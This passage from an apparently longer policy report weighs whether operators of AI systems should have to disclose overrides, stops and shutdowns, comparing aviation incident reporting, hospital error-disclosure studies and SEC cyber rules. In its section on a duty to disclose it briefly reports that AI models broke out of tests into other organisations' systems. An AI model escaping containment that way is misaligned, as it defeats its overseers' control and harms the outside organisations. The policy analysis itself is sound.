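A count of overrides in an AI service would first need a common unit. Suppose a user sends a chatbot 50 messages and a classifier flags the tenth. If one company switches models for that message only, the substitute writes one of the 50 answers, or 2%. If another company keeps the substitute for the rest of the conversation, as Anthropic's apps do by default, the substitute writes 41 answers, or 82%. Both companies could truthfully report one switch per 50 messages. They should publish the number of switches, the number of affected answers and the total number of answers.

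The definition of an override also has to cover other ways of achieving the same result. If a law counted only switches between models, a company could refuse flagged requests or have a filter rewrite the answers, and report no overrides. Remote advice to a driverless car similarly goes uncounted if the automation stays on. The count should list switches, refusals, rewritten answers and changes by staff separately, so that readers can see whether one fell because another rose.

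The subject of the requests matters as much as the type of road. A chatbot popular with biology students will trigger more safety checks than one used mostly for recipes, even if both use the same classifier. Reporting a separate rate for each subject would make the comparison fairer. Sending both services the same set of harmless and dangerous requests would be better still, because the mix of customers would not affect the result.

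A low rate of overrides may mean that the service rarely needs correcting or that the company's checks miss most problems. To tell which, readers need estimates of how many overrides were mistakes and how many dangerous requests got through. Without both estimates, a company could improve its published figure by making its checks less strict, just as Harbour could by telling its drivers to brake later.

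An outside auditor who samples the logs, as suggested for hidden safeguards, could also check whether the company has followed the published definition. For serious cases, the auditor should also read the full record, because the total can be correct even when the company's account of what happened is incomplete. A correct total would not have revealed the gaps in Cruise's account.

Until companies use the same definition, their figures are most useful for following one service over time. For that, the company needs to note any changes to its classifier, its definition or the requests it covers. Notes on routes and driver instructions alongside Nuro's figures would have given readers a much better idea of why its rate tripled.

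## Arguments for and against a duty to disclose

Most of the AI disclosures described so far were voluntary, and legislators who want to make them compulsory have little evidence from AI. Regulators in aviation, medicine and finance have more experience, which supports some objections to a duty to disclose better than others.

### The case for a duty

One argument for disclosure is that people can contest an override only if they know about it. The consumer organisation BEUC relies on this argument in its reading of the EU AI Act's right to an explanation. The argument assumes that the override affected people in a way they should be able to challenge. That is clearly true of candidate 4, whom a recruiter removed from a shortlist, and much less true of someone whose question about train times went to a different model.

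Disclosure would also help people who want to contest a shutdown. After the US government's directive against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* objected that the state could switch off a working system with nothing on the public record. It also argued that the ban would achieve little because other models were nearly as capable. In a simulated cyberattack run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models. More importantly, nobody outside the government could tell whether this comparison was relevant to the danger officials had in mind.

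Another argument for disclosure is that users may otherwise act on a false belief about what produced an answer. This assumes that they would behave differently if they knew. A programmer, for example, might check code more carefully if she knew a weaker model had written it. Anthropic accepted the point when it gave up its hidden safeguard, telling users, "You should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why." The argument justifies notifying users of an override but doesn't settle whether the override was right. Willison welcomed the visible safeguard but still thought Anthropic should drop that category of refusals entirely.

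Other organisations can also learn from a stop if they run similar systems and make similar mistakes. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a hill, killing 92 people. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake six weeks earlier, but United had warned only its own pilots. Christensen (2007), in *Learning from Incidents*, traces the first US reporting system for aviation incidents to this crash. AI companies seem to be in a similar position. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced nine days apart that their models had broken out of tests and into other organisations' systems, so an early warning from either could have helped the other. This argument supports reports to an authority or to other companies more than notices to individual users.

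Voluntary disclosure favours companies that stay quiet. If customers and journalists judge companies by the incidents they know about, an open company looks worse than a secretive one with the same problems. Evidence that openness has benefits may not be enough to persuade companies to disclose. Hospitals with programmes for openly admitting errors had reported fewer claims and lawsuits, yet *A systems approach to communication and resolution program implementation* (Mayer, 2017) noted that such programmes "remain the exception in healthcare". A legal duty would put companies on an equal footing only if someone enforced it. Otherwise, a company that ignored the law would gain an even larger advantage over those that obeyed.

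### Fear of liability and bad publicity

The most serious objection to a duty to disclose is that it could make operators slower to stop a dangerous system. If every stop leads to a public notice, and perhaps a lawsuit, a manager who is unsure about a fault may wait another day. The objection matters less for automated checks because nobody has to decide in the moment, but a company could still set its classifier to intervene less often.

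Nobody appears to have measured whether disclosure rules change how quickly AI companies stop their systems. Aviation has the best evidence on the related question of whether people report less when they expect exposure or punishment.

In 1997, Denmark's freedom of information law forced the civil aviation authority to release the contents of safety reports. Airlines and other operators complained, and accident investigators stopped giving the authority additional information. According to Christensen, a director at the authority, the number of reports had fallen by 1998 to half its 1996 level.

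The Danish parliament responded in 2001 by unanimously changing the law. Reporting became compulsory, the authority could no longer disclose the reports, and prosecutors could not use them against the people who filed them. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) gives the results of the first two years. Reports of problems in flight rose by more than 75%, and the authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002.

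The earlier fall is better evidence about publicity than the later rise, because the 2001 law introduced compulsion, confidentiality and immunity together, and any of them could have caused the rise. The authority also continued to inform the public through anonymised yearly summaries. From the reports, it found that aircraft strayed onto runways mainly during leisure flying at one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. It could learn and act on this without exposing any pilot.

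The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses an intermediary instead. Its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report problems to NASA, which removes names before passing on what it has learned. The FAA doesn't use these reports to punish anyone unless they concern a crime or an accident. If it learns of a violation from another source, it can still make a finding against the person. But it waives the fine or licence suspension if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or incompetence, and if the person reported it to NASA within ten days and had no violation in the previous five years. NASA says its analysts may not also work for the FAA or an airline.

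Punishing people for honest mistakes may discourage reporting. Moxon, writing for the aviation news site FlightGlobal, reported a warning from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, that unwarranted prosecutions create a "don't get caught" culture with few reports. Eurocontrol cited the prosecution of three Amsterdam controllers after a 1998 incident in which a Delta airliner abandoned its take-off because another aircraft was crossing the runway.

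This evidence supports the claim that exposure reduces reporting, but it does not show that exposure delays stops. A pilot who abandons a take-off may be saving her own life, so she is unlikely to hesitate because she will have to fill in a form later. A manager at an AI company usually faces no such danger and so may be more tempted to wait.

### What happened when hospitals admitted errors

Medicine provides evidence on whether disclosing errors leads to more legal claims. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman et al., 2010) studied the University of Michigan Health System. Starting in July 2001, the health system admitted fault and offered compensation when an internal investigation found a medical error. When the investigation found no error, the health system explained its conclusion and defended itself if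 necessary.

The study covered 1,131 claims reported between 1995 and 2007. Its main comparison was between the period before the programme began and the period after February 2003, when it was fully running:

| Monthly average | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All new claims per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Claims that led to lawsuits, per 100,000 encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Other claims, per 100,000 encounters | 4.90 | 3.77 |
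| Liability costs per $1,000 of operating revenue | $18.91 | $7.78 |

New claims fell by 36% and lawsuits by 65%. The drop in other claims was small enough to be due to chance.

The study had no control group, so it cannot show that the programme caused these changes. Michigan had restricted malpractice lawsuits in 1994, and claims were falling across the state during the later years of the study. As a partial substitute for a control group, Kachalia and colleagues cite the hospital's forecast, which predicted a roughly stable claims rate through 2008. The actual rate was more than 25% lower, but the forecast may have been wrong.

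The hospital also offered money each time it admitted an error, and it had its own insurer. An AI company that sent users a notice without offering a remedy might see different results. The share of claims for which the hospital paid compensation fell from 50.5% to 42.8%. This could be because the hospital made fewer serious errors, or because it didn't disclose every error.

Staff did not become less willing to report problems internally. They reported 2,660 incidents in the 2001 financial year and 15,650 in 2008. But reports had already jumped from 360 in 1998 to 2,622 in 2000, so the programme was not the only cause of the increase.

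A later study, *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals’ Malpractice Claims And Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018), compared trends at four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted a similar programme with trends at hospitals that did not. Claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four, and liability trends didn't worsen at any of them. But *Reassessing the Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims* (LeCraw, Montanera and Mroz, 2023) alleges three serious flaws in the study's statistics. LeCraw and colleagues report that two reviewers at the journal agreed with them and that at least one of the original researchers did not.

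A legal duty may also work differently from a voluntary programme. Pennsylvania passed a law in 2002 to improve the disclosure of medical errors. According to *Breaking the Silence*, a study of that law found that claims per 1,000 admissions didn't change, but settlements were much higher in disclosed cases. Hospitals may have disclosed the most serious injuries, which would have cost more anyway.

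Together, these studies suggest that admitting errors need not increase claims, at least when the organisation also offers compensation. They are only weak evidence that admitting errors reduces claims.

They may also understate the risk for an operator that discloses silent overrides. An injured patient usually knows that something went wrong, but candidate 4 has no reason to suspect that a recruiter overruled the software. A notice could therefore lead to a claim she would never otherwise have made. If her claim is valid, however, the employer has been saving money at her expense, and that saving is a poor reason for the law to protect its silence.

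### Trade secrets and private data

Companies also object that disclosure would reveal how their systems work. The industry group TechNet objected to the incident reports in California's SB 833 on trade secret grounds, and Waymo withheld the number of times its cars request advice from remote workers. Banks have made a related argument against the cybersecurity rules of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which require listed companies to tell investors about serious cyber incidents. In a joint letter described by ICBA (2026), an association of community banks, they warned that published operational details can guide attackers. AI companies are also concerned that people can probe a safeguard if they can see when it activates.

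This objection is much stronger for some kinds of information than for others. A system prompt, a complete log or a classifier's settings could be valuable to a competitor or an attacker. A notice that Claude Opus 5 answered a message instead of Opus 5.5 gives away very little. If the reason for an override is itself a trade secret, the operator could give it to a court or authority to weigh, as the EU Court of Justice required in the Austrian credit-check case.

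Privacy is seldom a good reason to withhold a notice from the person affected, since most of the data is about her, and the employer can leave out the recruiter's name. Publishing individual cases is riskier, and removing names may not prevent identification. Denmark's authority received thousands of reports a year, so it could keep a pilot anonymous. But only a few companies train the most advanced AI models, so a report that an unnamed developer had paused its largest training run would probably identify the developer to anyone who follows the industry.

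A regulator would then have to choose between publishing totals too general for others to learn much from and publishing details that identify the company. For pauses at large developers, naming the company would usually be better. A corporation has a weaker claim to anonymity than a pilot who made a mistake, and the staff involved could remain anonymous.

### The cost to small deployers

A duty to disclose would probably burden small organisations more in proportion to their size. ICBA says the SEC's rules do this to community banks. That is an interest group's view from another industry, but it is plausible for AI because much of the work of adding an override notice is the same however often an operator uses it. If adding one to a hiring system takes 20 hours, that is less than two seconds per override in the first year for an employer with 40,000 overrides a year, but half an hour per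 override for an employer with 40.

Providers can remove most of this difference by building the notice once for all their customers. If Anthropic added a ready-made notice to Claude's API, for example, a small airline would only have to leave it switched on. A law could therefore require providers to build the notice and deployers to show it.

Lawmakers could instead exempt small organisations, as the AI Kill Switch Act would through its revenue threshold. This makes sense for reports about catastrophic risks, which mostly concern large developers, but less so for notices to individuals, because an applicant loses just as much when a company with 15 employees unfairly removes her from a shortlist. The SEC gave smaller companies an extra 180 days before they had to start reporting incidents, rather than exempting them (Ballard Spahr, 2023).

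### Panic and damaged investigations

Some people fear that early announcements will alarm the public. In a poll cited by Klaassen and Frazier after the AI incidents of summer 2026, six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development to pause. The poll doesn't show that disclosure caused these opinions or that people are panicking, since those who learn about real incidents may have good reason to worry. To justify secrecy, a company would need evidence that a notice would lead people to do something harmful, such as giving up a medical system that still worked safely.

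A better reason to delay disclosure is that it can harm an investigation. In SIFMA's *Petition for Rulemaking on the Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance, and Incident* (2025), five financial industry groups asked the SEC to repeal its cybersecurity incident disclosure rule. They wrote that the rule had forced companies to announce ongoing incidents before they had finished investigating or repairing the damage. They also argued that the rule discourages candid internal communication and that criminals use it for extortion.

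Their example of extortion is the hacking group AlphV, which complained to the SEC that the software company MeridianLink had not disclosed a breach. The case shows that criminals will exploit a disclosure rule, but it doesn't show that a required disclosure harmed MeridianLink, because AlphV complained in November 2023, about a month before companies had to start complying.

For AI, the value of delaying disclosure depends on whether the attacker can already see the override. If a company shuts down a chatbot because someone has taken control of it, the attacker will notice immediately, so silence mainly keeps the information from customers. Silence is more useful during a covert investigation of a single account. TechNet's warning about unreliable early reports is a reason to keep the first notice short and correct it later.

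### Between full publicity and silence

Most of the objections are to publishing details early. A law can meet many of them by varying who receives the information and when. Rules on data breaches, cyber incidents and aviation each offer a model:

| Model | Who receives the information | Deadline | Main exception or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, report of a data breach | Data protection authority | 72 hours after the organisation becomes aware of it, where feasible | Breach unlikely to put people's rights at risk |
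| GDPR, notice of a data breach | People affected, if the risk to them is high | Without undue delay | Data unreadable to outsiders, for example because of encryption; high risk since removed |
| SEC cyber incident rule | Investors and the public | Four business days after the company finds the incident material | Substantial risk to national security or public safety |
| US aviation reporting | NASA, which publishes findings without names | Ten days, to qualify for a waiver of penalties | No protection for accidents, crimes or deliberate violations |

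The simplest compromise is the two-stage notice suggested earlier for shutdowns, in which the reasons follow the initial notice. The GDPR lets an organisation report a breach in stages if it doesn't yet have all the facts. If contacting each person would take disproportionate effort, it can make a public announcement instead. The SEC's rule also works in stages. SecureWorld's *New U.S. SEC Cybersecurity Rules Require Prompt Disclosures* explains that the first filing describes the nature, scope, timing and likely impact of the incident, and that the company files amendments as it learns more.

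The GDPR also requires organisations to document every breach, including those they don't have to report. An AI law could similarly require a log entry for every override and a notice only for those that affect someone.

The models differ in when the deadline starts. The SEC counts from when the company decides that an incident is material, meaning important to investors, rather than from when it discovers the incident. The company must decide "without unreasonable delay", as Cooley's *SEC Adopts Comprehensive Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements* (2023) notes, but it still has some control over the date. Suppose a company stops a chatbot on Monday 1 March 2027 because the chatbot has been giving dangerous medical advice. A rule like the GDPR's would require a report by Thursday 4 March. Under a rule like the SEC's, if the company took two weeks to decide that the incident was material,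 the announcement would be due on Friday 19 March. For an emergency stop, lawmakers could count from the moment the system stops, which the log should show to the second.

The SEC's rule may not last in its present form. In November 2026, A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* described a wide review of disclosure requirements, with some final rules expected in early 2027. ABA Banking Journal reports that the banks wanted parts of the cybersecurity rules repealed or, failing that, "cybersecurity incident" redefined by its impact. Such a definition would be a poor model for AI, because it would exclude stops that prevented all harm.

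Confidential reports with published totals would suit near misses and pauses in training. They address the fear of publicity, and even the SEC's critics accept some confidential reporting. In their petition, the SIFMA groups argue that public disclosure conflicts with confidential reports meant to protect critical infrastructure and warn potential victims. California's SB 53 already combines confidential reports with yearly totals. Denmark also published mainly statistics at first, but from 2004 it added analysis and an account of what the authority had done in response. California could do the same, since a total alone doesn't show other developers what to fix, and differences in definitions can distort it. People like candidate 4 would still need individual notices, because totals wouldn't help them.

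Lawmakers could also protect operators that stop an AI system quickly. For example, a stop would not count as an admission of fault if the operator reported it within ten days. As in aviation, the protection would not cover deliberate violations, and an injured person could still rely on other evidence.

In the US, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally prevents plaintiffs from using a safety measure taken after an injury to prove negligence or a defect. A company that halted a chatbot after the chatbot had injured someone could probably rely on this rule, though the rule would not prevent bad publicity or an investigation by a regulator.

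Many US states also keep doctors' apologies out of malpractice trials. A study by Ho and Liu, summarised in *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*, found that payments to patients were 13% lower in states with such laws. Patients may have settled for less because a doctor apologised, or because they could not use the apology as evidence. A law that protects prompt stops of AI systems should therefore leave the logs available to the people affected.

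If secrecy is temporarily necessary, the law can require someone other than the company to approve it. Under the SEC's rule, a company can delay disclosure only if the Attorney General determines in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, as National Law Review explains. The first delay lasts up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can add up to 30 more and, in extraordinary national security cases, a further 60. If the risk ends sooner, the company must file within four business days of being told, according to Anthony, a securities lawyer.

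This procedure would work for a company that wanted to delay a notice during a criminal investigation. It would work less well for a shutdown ordered by the government, like the one in June 2026, because the government would be approving its own secrecy. In those cases, a court could approve the delay instead, and the order could become public automatically when the delay expired.
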